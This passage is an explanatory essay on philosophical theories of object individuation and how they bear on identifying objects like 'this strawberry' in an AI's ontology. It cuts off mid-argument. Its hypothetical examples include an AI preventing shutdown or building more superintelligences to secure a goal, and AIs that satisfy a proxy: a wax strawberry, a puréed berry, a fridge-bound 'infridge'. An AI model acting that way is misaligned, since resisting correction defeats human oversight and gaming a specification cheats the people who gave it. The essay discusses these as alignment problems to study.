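# Theories of object individuation and the problem of identifying objects in an AI's ontology

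## What it means to point an AI at a strawberry

Individuation is whatever determines what counts as one object, where that object ends, and whether something encountered later is the same object. Philosophers have argued over it since antiquity, usually with ships, statues and rivers as their examples. It now matters in practice because engineers build AI systems that act on instructions about objects. Such a system plans with a model, an internal representation it uses to predict what will happen, and the model may not divide the world the way the system's users do. The AI's *ontology* consists of the kinds of things, properties and relations that the model uses to represent the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what really exists.) Anyone who tells an AI to fetch, copy or protect a strawberry relies on a link between the word "strawberry" and something in that ontology.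 How good that link can be depends partly on engineering and partly on what strawberries are.

The strawberry example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. In his 2018 conversation with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, he said that almost all of the difficulty of alignment is present in the modest-sounding task of making two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and putting them on a plate. The version his colleague Nate Soares gives in *A central AI alignment problem* also requires the AI to do nothing else afterward.

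Yudkowsky wanted a task that was hard enough to force the AI to invent its own biotechnology, but clearly physically possible and free of deep moral questions. He worried about what else an AI might do along the way. It could raise the odds of two strawberries ending up on the plate by building more superintelligences, preventing anyone from shutting it down, or putting up fortresses around the fruit. More basically, he worried that training a system hard on some goal does not give the system that goal, much as natural selection produced people who do not aim to maximize their reproductive fitness. He told Harris that getting the strawberries without wrecking the universe was "already 90% of the work, if not 99%". Soares explains what each clause of the task tests. Copying at the level of cells requires a capable AI. Getting the AI to copy a strawberry in particular requires the ability to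 direct it. If it stops afterwards, it is probably corrigible, meaning roughly that it stays within limits and lets people correct it or switch it off.

*What is it to solve the alignment problem* sets aside a strawberry-style definition of success as too minimal, because the whole problem deserves a fuller solution than safe access to one narrow capability. That disagreement can stay open here, since only a small part of the task concerns individuation, namely the link between the word "strawberry" and the AI's model. In a follow-up post, Soares calls finding an AI's concepts, in a way that survives changes in its ontology, "step one" towards directing its motivations at the content of one of them. He also considers "diamond" a much simpler concept than "strawberry" or "cellularly identical", which is one reason the diamond maximizer, an imagined AI that turns as much of the universe as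 possible into diamond, is an easier exercise. A complete account of strawberries would not resolve Yudkowsky's main worry. But a method for giving an AI a chosen goal requires the goal to be specified in terms that connect with the AI's model, and for this task that depends on what strawberries are.

### Ontology identification and the pointers problem

Ontology identification is the task of finding what in an AI's model, if anything, corresponds to something people mean, and of keeping track of it as the model changes. Finding it is hard because an AI's model of a kitchen might consist of molecules and forces, or of several thousand unlabeled numbers, and nothing in it has to behave the way people expect a strawberry to. Even if an engineer finds a good match, it could disappear when the AI learns a more economical way to represent plants. Peter de Blanc calls these episodes "ontological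 crises". A revolution in physics could cause one, but a change in the most efficient way to compute something may do so much sooner.

A system that has read millions of pages about fruit may have an excellent model of how people use the word "strawberry", but something must still connect that knowledge to whatever part of its model it consults when it predicts what a plan will put on the plate. Defining success by what the camera shows would not solve the problem, since a photograph of two strawberries in front of the lens would then count. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* addresses a closely related problem: how to train a model to report facts it has represented but the camera does not show, such as that someone has tampered with the camera.

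*The Pointers Problem* (2020), by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the most careful general statement of the difficulty. Wentworth starts from the observation that people care about things they never directly observe. A person infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches the eye. Statisticians call such things *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that are not observed themselves. People also care about the real values of these variables rather than their own estimates. For example, someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants the friend to actually be happy, and does not merely want to believe it.

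Let *O* be what a person observes and *L* the latent variables in the person's model. The person's preferences are a function *u*(*L*) that assigns a number to each state of *L*. Since the person never observes *L*, they can only act on the expected value of *u*(*L*) given *O* and a choice of action, which is defined only within their own model. An AI whose model uses different variables, *M*, needs a translation *f* from states of *M* to states of *L* so that it can score outcomes by the person's preferences, as *u*(*f*(*M*)). The pointers problem is to say what *f* is, when it exists, and what makes a translation correct.

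Wentworth's examples show how this goes wrong. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a distant country, but the person ranks it lower only if a picture happens to show evidence of the genocide, probably in a news broadcast. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news, because it has learned the person's estimate instead of the thing being estimated. Similarly, an AI asked for a strawberry could supply a wax one, as long as nobody noticed the difference. In another example, a person sincerely wants ghosts to be happy. If ghosts don't exist, neither better sensors nor more knowledge of that person will help the AI find the variable the person cares about. If the AI adopts the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes and predicts badly, but if it keeps its own, the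 things the person cares about may not be defined there.

Wentworth's argument assumes an idealized person who reasons probabilistically without error and has a clear boundary with their surroundings. This strengthens the argument in one respect, because the mismatch can't be blamed on human bias or confusion. The argument establishes that latent variables *can* lack a counterpart, but not how many everyday ones do. Wentworth is fairly hopeful about trees, because the concept picks up a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Examining one tree gives information about others, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this. Strawberries seem closer to trees than to ghosts. But a recurring pattern shows only that there is something to learn about strawberries in general. It doesn't establish where one strawberry stops, or whether the one on the plate is the one that was there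 yesterday.

### What exists and what a model represents

A model can represent things that do not exist and omit things that do. Some people's models include ghosts, which presumably do not exist, while strawberries contained molecules long before anyone's model included them. So an engineer cannot infer what is inside an AI from a philosophical theory of which objects exist without a further premise, roughly that a model must represent what exists in order to predict well.

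That premise has some support, because representing objects such as Wentworth's trees is useful for prediction. But a simulation that tracked every molecule in the kitchen, though impossible in practice, would predict how the strawberry falls, bruises and rots without containing an entry for it. The strawberry would be present only implicitly, as something one could compute from the molecules' positions if one knew which molecules to include. Each way of choosing them yields a *candidate*, one of the things or structures in a model that "the strawberry" might pick out.

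A theory of what exists affects how to treat the candidates. If strawberries have boundaries that don't depend on anyone's opinion, then one candidate is right, and linking to any other is a mistake that better science could in principle correct. Someone who holds that, strictly speaking, only particles exist will see no fault in a model without strawberries, and will look for an arrangement of particles to stand in for the fruit. If the boundaries come from human habits of speech and use, an AI would have to study people to find them, because it couldn't find them by examining the fruit.

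### One kind, one individual, and exact likeness

Any strawberry will satisfy the request "put a strawberry on the plate", but only one will satisfy "put this strawberry on the plate", so the two requests must be linked to an AI's model in different ways. An AI could sort strawberries from raspberries without error and still have nothing in its model that tracks one particular berry in a full punnet. Research on AI concepts has tended to blur this distinction. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes loose handling of it in work on natural latents, Wentworth's proposal about which variables different models should share. The paper offers a first list of concepts for testing the mathematics, which pairs the category of balls with one ball nicknamed Bluey, and dogs in general with a dog called Fido. The list leaves parts and composition for later, although the question of what belongs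 to Fido seems likely to arise early.

"Identical" also has two senses. Yudkowsky's two strawberries are identical in that they are exactly alike in some respect, but they are not one and the same thing. Likeness comes in degrees. Let *c*(*x*) be a full description of *x*'s cells, giving their number, types and arrangement, and let *m*(*x*) be the corresponding description of its molecules. For the two strawberries *a* and *b*, the task requires *c*(*a*) = *c*(*b*) but allows *m*(*a*) and *m*(*b*) to differ. Being the same thing, *a* = *b*, does not come in degrees. It requires that whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*, a condition often called Leibniz's law. Two strawberries at opposite ends of a plate fail this condition however closely they match, because one is on the left and the other is not.

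An account of individuation has to settle where a single strawberry ends, what kind of thing it is, and when a later thing is the same strawberry. Trying to carry out the task shows that the question of kind is harder than it looks. Suppose a laboratory tries to grow matching strawberries by stripping the plant's genome to a minimum and raising the fruit in darkness and weightlessness, detached from any plant, from cells that divide only on a signal. At some point in the stripping, the result presumably stops being a strawberry, and the AI cannot count its plan as a success until someone has specified that point.

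Kind also affects the other two questions. "Strawberry" is a *sortal*, a term that specifies what a thing is, and therefore how to count things of that kind and when one of them persists. "Red" is not a sortal. Nobody can say how many red things are on a plate that holds one strawberry, because the strawberry, its left half and every patch of its skin are all red. Sortals also seem to bring *persistence conditions* with them, which are the changes an object of a given kind can and cannot survive. A strawberry can survive a bruise but not being made into jam, though the sugar in it might survive both.

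### When the linking problem is well-posed

In the early twentieth century, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and the solution changes only slightly when the data change slightly. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar meets all three conditions. Working out the bar's earlier temperatures from its present ones fails the third, because heat flow smooths out fine variations so quickly that a tiny error in the present measurements can lead to an enormous error in the earlier temperatures.

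The same conditions also apply to the link between a phrase and a model. Hadamard did not extend them this way, and a philosopher of objects could reject the extension without inconsistency, but it provides a definite standard for judging every view.

Existence requires at least one candidate that fits, which is not guaranteed. Wentworth argues in *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025) that most goals make sense only if certain patterns hold in the environment. His example is a linear pecking order among hens. An instruction to feed the top hen first has no meaning in a flock where Anna pecks Bella, Bella pecks Clara and Clara pecks Anna.

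Uniqueness requires that only one candidate fit, ignoring differences that do not matter for the task. If two candidates differ by a single water molecule, they count as the same strawberry for the task of laying a table. A difference over whether the green leaves are included does matter when making jam. Whether a problem meets the uniqueness requirement can therefore depend on the purpose as well as on the fruit.

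Stability requires the answer to stay the same under small changes in the data or model. One more photograph, for example, should not move the link from the strawberry to the bowl. Unlike with Hadamard's equations, showing that an answer survived a change of model requires matching candidates in the old model with candidates in the new one, which is itself ontology identification. The match may be obvious when the change is slight, but if the AI has replaced its whole ontology, a claim of stability can be circular.

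Well-posedness is only a minimum requirement, because a link can meet all three conditions and still be wrong. For example, "the largest red cone-shaped thing on the plate" will often reliably pick out exactly one item, but that item may be made of wax.

When the conditions fail, it matters whether the answer is unknown or there is no answer. A question is *indeterminate* if no fact settles it. For example, it may be indeterminate whether a drop of juice drying on the skin is still part of the strawberry. The indeterminacy might lie in the world, so that even a complete description of the molecules and of everything people mean would leave the question open, though philosophers dispute whether this can happen. It might lie in the human concept, if the facts about the molecules are definite but English speakers have never decided whether "strawberry" includes such drops. Or the world and the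 concept might both be determinate, but the AI has two internal variables, one that tracks the fruit with the drop and one that tracks it without, and nothing in its training or the engineers' method favours either.

The remedy depends on where the problem lies. If the link on the AI's side is imprecise, more examples or a better method can repair it. Neither can reveal a decision that people have never made, although people can make one when asked. If the world itself is indeterminate, a stipulation may still guide the AI, but it will not describe an existing fact. Locating the fault on the AI's side also assumes that the AI has something like a concept. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) addresses how to tell whether it does, a question that researchers have also raised about animals and infants.

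### Five cases about one strawberry

An ordinary twenty-gram strawberry is about nine tenths water, or roughly 6 × 10²³ water molecules. Five cases involving this strawberry distinguish the theories of individuation.

A strawberry comes off the plant with a cap, made up of a ring of green leaves and a stub of stem. Is the cap part of the strawberry? The shopkeeper weighs it with the rest, and the cook cuts it off. Botany doesn't help much, since to a botanist the red flesh is the swollen end of a flower stalk and the true fruits are the hard specks on its surface. The answer matters for Yudkowsky's task because if the flesh of two strawberries matches cell for cell but their caps do not, someone has to decide whether the AI has succeeded.

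As the strawberry ripens on its plant over a week, it swells, softens and turns from white to red. Water enters through the stem and evaporates through the skin, sugars arrive, and carbon dioxide leaves. By the end of the week, many of its original molecules are gone. Almost everybody would call it the same strawberry, so the case mostly tests whether a theory can give that answer and explain it.

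In the rebuild case, a machine crushes the strawberry to pulp, keeps every molecule, and later returns each one to its old position. People's intuitions are less steady here. If the result is the original strawberry, it is hard to say where that strawberry was while it was pulp. But it would also be odd to call the result a new strawberry when it has the same matter and structure as the old one.

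A machine could build an atom-for-atom replica of a strawberry out of other matter while the original lies next to it. The replica would be more like the original than Yudkowsky asked for, so it would meet his request for the plate if something that never grew can be a strawberry. It would not satisfy someone who wanted the original back.

The ripening, the rebuild and the replica pull apart three things that normally go together:

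| Case | Same matter? | Same arrangement? | Unbroken history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripening | In part | No | Yes |
| Rebuild | Yes | Yes, after a gap | No |
| Replica | No | Yes | No |

If sameness depends only on matter, a strawberry taken apart and rebuilt from the same matter is still the same strawberry, but it is hard to explain how a strawberry remains the same one as it ripens and its matter changes. If sameness depends only on arrangement, an exact replica cannot be distinguished from the original. Requiring an unbroken history fits the ordinary view that a ripening strawberry remains the same one, but it implies that the rebuilt strawberry is a new one.

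Water molecules constantly work loose from a strawberry's skin, and it seems impossible to say whether some of them still belong to the strawberry. Suppose that only a thousand are in doubt. Each could be in or out, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) collections of molecules, all in nearly the same place and all equally good candidates for being the strawberry. A person who asked for a strawberry would not notice which collection the AI had put on the plate. But the choice may not stay harmless when a powerful system searches for the easiest way to satisfy a description.

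## Objects individuated by their kind

Most of the candidates for being the strawberry are collections of molecules that nobody has ever wanted to refer to. One old way to narrow them down is to ask what kind of thing the speaker means. The logician Gottlob Frege observed that a person can count the same stack as one deck or as fifty-two cards. Spinoza had made a similar point in 1674, when he wrote that someone holding a penny and a dollar will not think of the number two until they call both by a single name, such as "coin". The most ambitious version of the idea is that a thing's kind determines both how to count it and what changes it can survive.

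According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals*, John Locke coined the word "sortal" in 1690. He distinguished a thing's real essence, the mostly hidden constitution that nature gives it, from its nominal essence, the idea by which people classify it. He did not make clear which of the two a sortal name conveys. Science can discover what a strawberry can survive if the name conveys a real essence, but the answer depends on how people classify strawberries if it conveys a nominal one.

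P. F. Strawson revived the term *sortal* in *Individuals* (1959), where a sortal supplies a principle for distinguishing and counting the particulars it covers. Counting depends on distinguishing, since exactly two strawberries are on the plate if and only if there are strawberries *x* and *y* on it such that *x* ≠ *y*, and every strawberry *z* on it satisfies *z* = *x* or *z* = *y*. But crude standards for "=" are enough here, such as that things in entirely separate places are different and things in the same place at the same time are the same. Those standards don't settle how to count two berries that have grown fused together, or whether today's berry is the same one as yesterday's. So someone can count strawberries without knowing what changes a strawberry can survive.

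Conversely, people seem able to identify an object over time without being able to count objects of its kind. The Oxford philosopher David Wiggins, who developed the view furthest, pointed out that the Pope's crown is made up of crowns, so "How many crowns is he wearing?" has no definite answer. People can still tell whether it is the crown he wore last year. Wiggins therefore stopped requiring sortals to support counting and focused instead on what a thing is and how long it lasts.

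### Tracing a thing by what it does

Leibniz's law works well for proving that objects are distinct. If today's berry grew in Kent and the one in yesterday's photograph grew in Spain, they are two berries. The law is much less useful for proving sameness, because nobody can check every property. Even checking every internal property would not be enough, since two spheres alone in a universe could match in color, weight and composition and still be two. In *Identity, Individuation and Substance* (2012), Wiggins looks for a more usable sufficient condition for identity and finds that it depends on what kind of thing the objects are. Two glimpses are of the same strawberry if a single strawberry's history connects them, and one has to know what sort of history strawberries have.

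Some sortals apply for only part of a career. A kitten that grows up stops being a kitten without ceasing to exist. "Kitten" is a *phase sortal*, and so is "ripe fruit": when a white strawberry reddens, a ripe fruit is on the plant that was not there before, but no new object is. A *substance sortal* applies to a thing for as long as it exists. Wiggins (1967), in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, separates two claims that are easy to run together:

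- D(i): for every thing *x* and every time *t* at which *x* exists, there is a sortal *g* such that *x* is a *g* at *t*.
- D(ii): for every thing *x*, there is a sortal *g* such that *x* is a *g* at every time *t* at which *x* exists.

A succession of phases (green fruit, white fruit, ripe fruit) would be enough to satisfy D(i). D(ii) requires one kind that the object belongs to for as long as it exists, and it does not follow from D(i), just as "everyone has a mother" does not imply that someone is everyone's mother. Wiggins supports D(ii) by arguing that phase sortals are restrictions of more general ones. For example, a boy is a human being who is male and immature, and a ripe fruit is a fruit in a certain condition. In later work he adds that D(ii) best explains why people agree so widely about what has survived.

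Brian Weatherson disputes that explanation in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, the 2001 book in which Wiggins restated the theory. People do not even agree on whether a corpse is the thing that was once alive, and where they do agree, the reason may be shared interests and habits of speech. If so, we should expect agreement about familiar cases and disagreement about new ones, which is roughly what happens. People can tell when a pig has survived, but they are unsure about software or a relocated football team. This seems to be a serious objection because it removes much of the evidence for D(ii), although D(ii) could still be true.

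The lasting kind has to determine which changes its members tolerate. Wiggins thinks that for living things it does so through a principle of activity, the characteristic way things of that kind develop, act and react. Artefacts such as clocks have a function instead. A strawberry's activity begins after pollination, when the specks on its surface release a hormone that makes the flesh beneath them swell. The flesh ripens, and in the wild an animal eats it and scatters the specks. The view's best result is that molecular turnover doesn't threaten the berry's identity, because someone who traces the berry by following this process expects molecules to come and go.

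Yet a strawberry is an organ of a plant rather than an organism. Once picked, it gains no more sugar, and it mostly respires and then rots. If a strawberry's continued existence depended only on the activity characteristic of its kind, picking it could plausibly end its existence. A defender can answer that the living tissue carries on some of the same processes for days, but then someone has to decide how much of the activity is enough for the strawberry to still exist.

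People can use the word "water-vole" without knowing the biology of water-voles. In *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, Wiggins contrasts it with "house", which Aristotle could define outright as a shelter against wind, rain and heat. "Water-vole" has to be explained starting from examples. Something is a water-vole if it is relevantly like *that* animal, and what counts as relevant depends partly on the animal's nature, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, people picked out gold by pointing at samples long before chemists found that it was the element with atomic number 79. Locke's nominal and real essences can therefore both help to define a kind, since people choose the specimens and the nature of those specimens determines much of what else belongs with them.

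### The same strawberry but different molecules

The British philosopher Peter Geach drew a more radical conclusion from the question "the same what?" He argued that sameness is always relative to a kind, so *a* and *b* can be the same *F* but different *G*s. A boat moored in one spot for two days is on the same river but not on the same water. Likewise, Sunday's berry would be the same strawberry as Monday's but a different collection of molecules.

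Wiggins showed that this conflicts with Leibniz's law. Let *a* be Monday's berry and *b* Sunday's, and suppose each really is a collection of molecules.

1. *a* is the same strawberry as *b*. (Geach's description)
2. *a* is not the same collection as *b*. (Geach's description)
3. Whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. (from 1, by Leibniz's law)
4. *a* is the same collection as *a*. (every collection is the same collection as itself)
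5. *a* is the same collection as *b*. (from 3 and 4, replacing the second *a* in 4 with *b*)

Line 5 contradicts line 2. The argument uses nothing peculiar to strawberries, so it applies to any pair of kinds.

Geach's defenders usually reply by denying line 3, because they think "the same strawberry" carries over some properties but not all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002), mathematicians often use relations like this. Two whole numbers are congruent modulo 3 if their difference is a multiple of 3, as with 2 and 11. Replacing 2 with 11 in a sum never changes the remainder after division by 3, but 2 is even and 11 is odd. The position is therefore coherent, but its defenders still need to specify which properties carry over for each kind, and the entry reports little systematic work on that.

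The omission matters in practice. If an AI learns that somebody sprayed the berry with pesticide on Monday, it can use Leibniz's law to conclude that the berry on Sunday's plate has been sprayed. Without the law, it needs a separate justification for each such inference. Wiggins considered a weaker law, on which whatever is true of *a* *as an F* is true of *b* *as an F*. This law fits cases like that of a man who signs a letter as managing director and not as Lord Mayor. It doesn't fit the berry, because nobody sprays a berry *as* a fruit or *as* a collection of molecules.

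Critics of relative identity should concede that it offers a quick answer to the problem of the fuzzy surface. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰ collections of molecules are different collections but the same strawberry, so the plate holds one strawberry. But such a relation can be easy to define. Geach himself coined "surman" for a man considered under his surname, so that two men called Jones are the same surman. Calling this relation identity does not make the Joneses one of anything. An advocate of relative identity has to explain why "same strawberry" is better than "same surman".

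Wiggins kept Leibniz's law but distinguished two meanings of "is". Suppose a jug breaks and a visitor glues the pieces together as a coffee pot. If the jug and the coffee pot were both identical to the collection of china pieces, they would be identical to each other. But the coffee pot did not exist until the jug was gone. So in "the jug is a collection of china pieces", "is" must mean "consists of", as it does in "the soufflé is eggs and milk". Likewise, the strawberry consists of one collection of molecules on Monday and another on Sunday, and is identical to neither.

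### Two things in one place

This solution has a drawback, which again follows from Leibniz's law. Crushing the strawberry destroys it but seems to leave the mass of tissue that made it up, ruined, in the bowl. So the tissue could survive something the strawberry could not, and by Leibniz's law they are two things. Yet before the crushing they occupy exactly the same space and share every molecule, and each weighs twenty grams, as do the two together. Philosophers call this *coincidence*. Wiggins accepts it only between things of different kinds.

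The argument for two things holds even if the berry and its tissue have the same history. Their histories usually differ, because the berry's tissue changes while the berry lasts. But suppose a laboratory assembled the tissue and the berry in one step and later burned both at once. The tissue could still have survived being crushed, which the berry could not.

The strawberry and the tissue have the same molecules in the same arrangement, the same surroundings and, in the laboratory case, the same history, so what could make only one of them able to survive crushing? Michael Burke pressed this question in the early 1990s, and Karen Bennett calls it the grounding problem in a 2004 paper. Answering that one is a strawberry and the other is a mass of tissue leaves a similar problem, because something would then have to make only one of them a strawberry.

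Burke's solution is that there is just one object, which is both a strawberry and a mass of tissue. Its dominant kind, here presumably "strawberry", determines what it can survive. This avoids putting two objects in the same place, but it implies that crushing the berry creates a new mass of tissue without adding any matter. On behalf of those who accept coincidence, Bennett explores the opposite possibility, that every possible pattern of survivable and fatal changes belongs to some object in that place. This removes the need to explain why only these two patterns are present, but it means the plate holds a vast number of objects. One could also accept the difference in what the strawberry and the tissue can survive as a brute fact, or attribute it to people's concepts.

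Another reply, from David Lewis, is that there is only one object, and "could have survived crushing" can express different properties depending on whether the speaker calls it a strawberry or a mass of tissue. We can then say without contradiction that the mass of tissue could have survived crushing and the strawberry could not, so Leibniz's law does not show that they are two objects. This seems more parsimonious than positing two coinciding objects, but it undermines the idea that the berry's kind, rather than how someone describes it, determines what it can survive.

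An AI serving breakfast can ignore the difference between a strawberry and its tissue, because the two always arrive together. The difference matters when the AI is told to keep this strawberry safe. If the AI links "this strawberry" to the tissue, it can purée the berry and still preserve everything it was told to keep. Photographs of intact strawberries cannot show whether an AI has linked the word to the strawberry or to the tissue, because every such photograph is consistent with both.

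### Counting fruits and counting plants

The view also requires the world or the speaker to supply one suitable kind, which can be hard, as strawberries show. Botanists count the specks on a strawberry, called achenes, as the true fruits. Each holds one seed, and a typical strawberry has about two hundred. A cook therefore counts a strawberry as one fruit, while a botanist counting achenes counts about two hundred. The botanist can also count it as one *aggregate* fruit, because all the achenes come from a single flower. None of these counts is mistaken. The simplest explanation is that "fruit" has several meanings, and a sortalist can easily accept this, because speakers only have to make clear which meaning they intend.

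The plants are more difficult. A strawberry plant sends out runners, horizontal stems that take root and form new plants. The connecting stem eventually withers. Suppose one plant, grown from seed, has produced five rooted daughters, each on its own runner, and two of the runners are still intact.

| What counts as one plant | Plants in the bed |
|---|---|
| Everything descended from one seed without sexual reproduction | 1 |
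| Whatever is still physically connected | 4 |
| Each rooted crown | 6 |

Botanists use the first count when they study genetic variation and the third when they study how plants compete for light and soil. They call the descendants of one seed a *genet* and each separately rooted unit a *ramet*. Growers propagate a commercial variety by runners, so plants of that variety on farms hundreds of miles apart may belong to one genet.

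The two botanical kinds overlap in a way that the two kinds of fruit do not, so saying that "plant" is ambiguous too does not fully resolve the case. A seedling that has not yet put out a runner is both a whole genet and a single ramet. If it then spreads by runners and frost kills its original crown a year later, the ramet is dead but the genet lives on in the daughter plants. So the seedling seems to belong to two kinds whose criteria imply different lifespans for it.

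The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wiggins, Substances, and Sortals* presents an artificial case with the same structure, a sword-stick whose owner removes the blade and fills the cane with resin. The object is no longer a sword but is still the same walking stick. Wiggins replied that the sword-stick ceases to exist and a walking stick replaces it, which the entry reasonably judges ad hoc. The entry also suggests that such cases do not arise in nature. The strawberry seedling looks like a counterexample, unless one treats it as two coincident things, which brings back the grounding problem.

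Wiggins addresses cases of this sort in *Activity, Process, Continuant, Substance, Organism* (2016), which defends a sortalist treatment of plant colonies, slime moulds and colonial siphonophores (animals such as the Portuguese man-of-war, whose units resemble both organs and organisms). A more general difficulty is where in the biological hierarchy the right kinds lie. Wiggins's account centers on species, but two of his favorite examples, "elm" and "frog", name a genus and an order. "Strawberry" covers a genus of about twenty species, and the garden strawberry is a hybrid of two of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of biology now deny that even species have essences. An individual could still belong to its species essentially, but the nature that the specimens were supposed to reveal becomes harder to find.

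### The view applied to the five cases

The view works best for ripening. The berry's kind includes a course of growth. Monday's white berry and Sunday's red one are stages of that growth, so there is one strawberry throughout.

The theory is less help in deciding whether the strawberry includes its cap. The stem and leaves belong to the structure that feeds the growing fruit, which is some reason to include them. But a cook can cut them off without destroying the strawberry, so they are at most a part it can lose. Wiggins allows that it can be settled which mountain someone means even if the mountain's edge is not, and presumably the same goes for the strawberry and its cap. The same answer applies to the fuzzy surface. There is one strawberry, and nothing picks out one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ collections as its exact extent. In his review, Weatherson finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the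 theory, because if knowing a thing's kind fixes how far it extends in time, it is odd that it leaves open how far it extends in space.

In the rebuild case, crushing the strawberry stops its characteristic activity, so that strawberry ceases to exist. Wiggins thinks it absurd that a building could exist again after being destroyed, and the same should hold for a strawberry. The machine therefore produces at best a new strawberry. A watch taken apart for repair more plausibly survives, because its kind depends on a function that dismantling interrupts but does not destroy.

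The replica is certainly not the original, since the two lie side by side. Wiggins holds that whether *a* is *b* depends only on *a* and *b*, so destroying the original would not make the replica identical to it. It is less clear whether the replica is a strawberry. It matches the specimens in every present respect, but it never grew, and the theory does not determine whether something must have grown to be relevantly like them.

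### Supplying the kind

On this view, ontology identification requires someone to specify the kind, and the AI's model must either contain that kind or have the means to build it. People could specify the kind with examples, as they did with gold. This helps with stability, because the specimens stay the same if the AI revises its biology, and the new theory can be an improved account of the same kind. But examples from a shop will not settle whether a lab-made berry qualifies, or whether "plant" means a genet or a ramet.

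Database designers have tried to define kinds explicitly. In 1994 Nicola Guarino and colleagues defined a sortal, for use in knowledge representation, as a term that never applies to a proper part of anything it applies to and never applies to a thing for only an instant. "Student" qualifies because no part of a student is a student. "Strawberry plant" does not qualify if two plants joined by a runner count as one, because each is also a strawberry plant. Rules like these can work in a system whose categories people write by hand, but there is no obvious way to apply them to a trained model whose state is several thousand unlabeled numbers.

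A model of molecules and forces might contain no strawberries but still let someone construct the kind "strawberry" by searching for matter that behaves as a growing fruit does. The constructed kind would be adequate if it picked out the right things in new circumstances, but the theory of sortals gives no method for checking whether it does. The link fails Hadamard's first condition, existence, if no such construction exists, and his second, uniqueness, if several fit the examples.

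The philosopher Michael Ayers argues that people can follow a unified, cohesive body through space whether or not they know what kind of thing it is. Weatherson gives everyday examples that support this, including the latch that holds a laptop's lid shut and the button that opens its disc tray. People have no trouble finding these again, though neither clearly falls under the sort of sortal Wiggins needs. Wiggins answers that "body" is too generic to pick out an object unless a more specific term like "dog" or "ball" is supplied. Ayers seems to be right about a robot carrying a berry across a kitchen. Cohesion would let the robot track the berry, along with the cap and any leaf stuck to the skin, and it would let the robot track a wax strawberry just as reliably.

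## Countless overlapping objects, or none at all

In Wiggins's theory, a way of dividing up the contents of a plate picks out objects if it follows a suitable kind, such as strawberry. Few divisions do, and most of the rest pick out nothing. Some philosophers see no good reason to favor these few divisions and hold that every division picks out objects, so the strawberry exists alongside an astronomical number of objects nobody has named. Others hold that the plate contains no strawberry, only particles arranged in a certain way.

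The generous view starts from *unrestricted composition*, the universalist claim that any material things compose a further thing, their *fusion*. Some things compose a fusion when each of them is part of it and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. In *The Argument from Vagueness*, Korman gives the example of a scattered object made up of a person's nose and the Eiffel Tower.

The number of fusions grows exponentially with the number of particles. Suppose there are *n* particles that have no parts of their own. We specify a fusion by deciding whether each particle is in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible selections. The empty selection composes nothing, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Three particles yield seven objects: the particles themselves, three pairs and one trio. If we treat the 6 × 10²³ water molecules in a strawberry as the particles, the number of fusions has about 1.8 ×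 10²³ digits.

Universalists have an explanation for why nobody notices these objects. Someone who looks in the fridge and says "there's no beer" is talking only about the fridge, and perhaps people who deny that there are nose-towers are likewise talking only about ordinary things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) reports a good objection. The first speaker will take the claim back if asked whether there is really no beer anywhere in the world. But people who say that nothing has both fins and feathers tend to stand by their claim when asked whether there is really no such thing, such as the fusion of half a trout and half a turkey.

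### Parts in time

W. V. O. Quine, David Lewis and Theodore Sider held that objects have parts in time as well as in space. *Temporal Parts* (2008) describes this theory as the claim that time resembles space in how things have parts. A strawberry has a Tuesday part and a Wednesday part, just as it has a left half and a right half. Parsons (2006), in *Review of Four-dimensionalism*, quotes Quine's point that a person can bathe in the same river twice by bathing in two different stages of it. The theory easily solves Geach's puzzle about the berry without changing Leibniz's law, because Monday's stage and Sunday's stage are different things, with different molecules, and both are parts of one strawberry.

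If composition is also unrestricted across time, then for any choice of moments, and any choice of things existing at each, some object consists of exactly those things and exists only at those moments. For *n* particles that last through *k* moments, that gives 2ⁿᵏ − 1 objects, so three particles and two moments give 63. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is the "klable", which consists of a kitchen table from midnight until noon every day and a living-room table from noon until midnight.

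The philosopher Eli Hirsch invented a subtler example in the 1970s, the *incar*. In *Objects*, Korman describes an incar as something that, at its full size, looks just like a car in a garage but ceases to exist if its matter leaves the garage. He argues that there are no such things. Someone who believes in temporal parts can construct an object with this history by fusing whatever portions of the car are inside the garage at each moment. A doctrine that admits even more objects adds that some object there *could not* exist outside a garage.

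Incars seem silly, but it is hard to say how they differ from islands. An island supposedly stops existing when the sea covers it, although nothing inside it has changed, much as an incar does when the car leaves the garage. If a change in surroundings can end the island, it is unclear why it can't end the incar. One reply is that a submerged island still exists and has only stopped being an island, as a kitten stops being a kitten when it grows up. That seems right about islands, but it gives no reason to deny that there are incars.

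An *infridge* is an object that matches a strawberry for as long as the strawberry is in the refrigerator and ceases to exist when someone takes the strawberry out. If an engineer teaches an AI what "this strawberry" refers to with a hundred photographs, all taken inside a refrigerator, every photograph fits the infridge as well as the strawberry. An AI that links the phrase to the infridge and has orders to keep "this strawberry" in existence will never let anyone take the strawberry out, whether to eat it or to move it to another refrigerator.

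### The argument from vagueness

Universalists' most influential argument for believing in such things was devised by Lewis and refined by Sider. The machine from the rebuild case can illustrate it. The machine starts with a bowl of pulp and returns one molecule at a time to its old position until there is an intact strawberry.

1. If some things compose a further thing and others do not, a series of tiny steps can lead from a case without composition to a case with it.
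2. Any such series contains either a sharp cut-off or borderline cases, in which it is vague whether the things compose anything.
3. There is no sharp cut-off. Moving one molecule by a hair's breadth could not explain why a new object exists.
4. There are no borderline cases.
5. So composition happens always or never.

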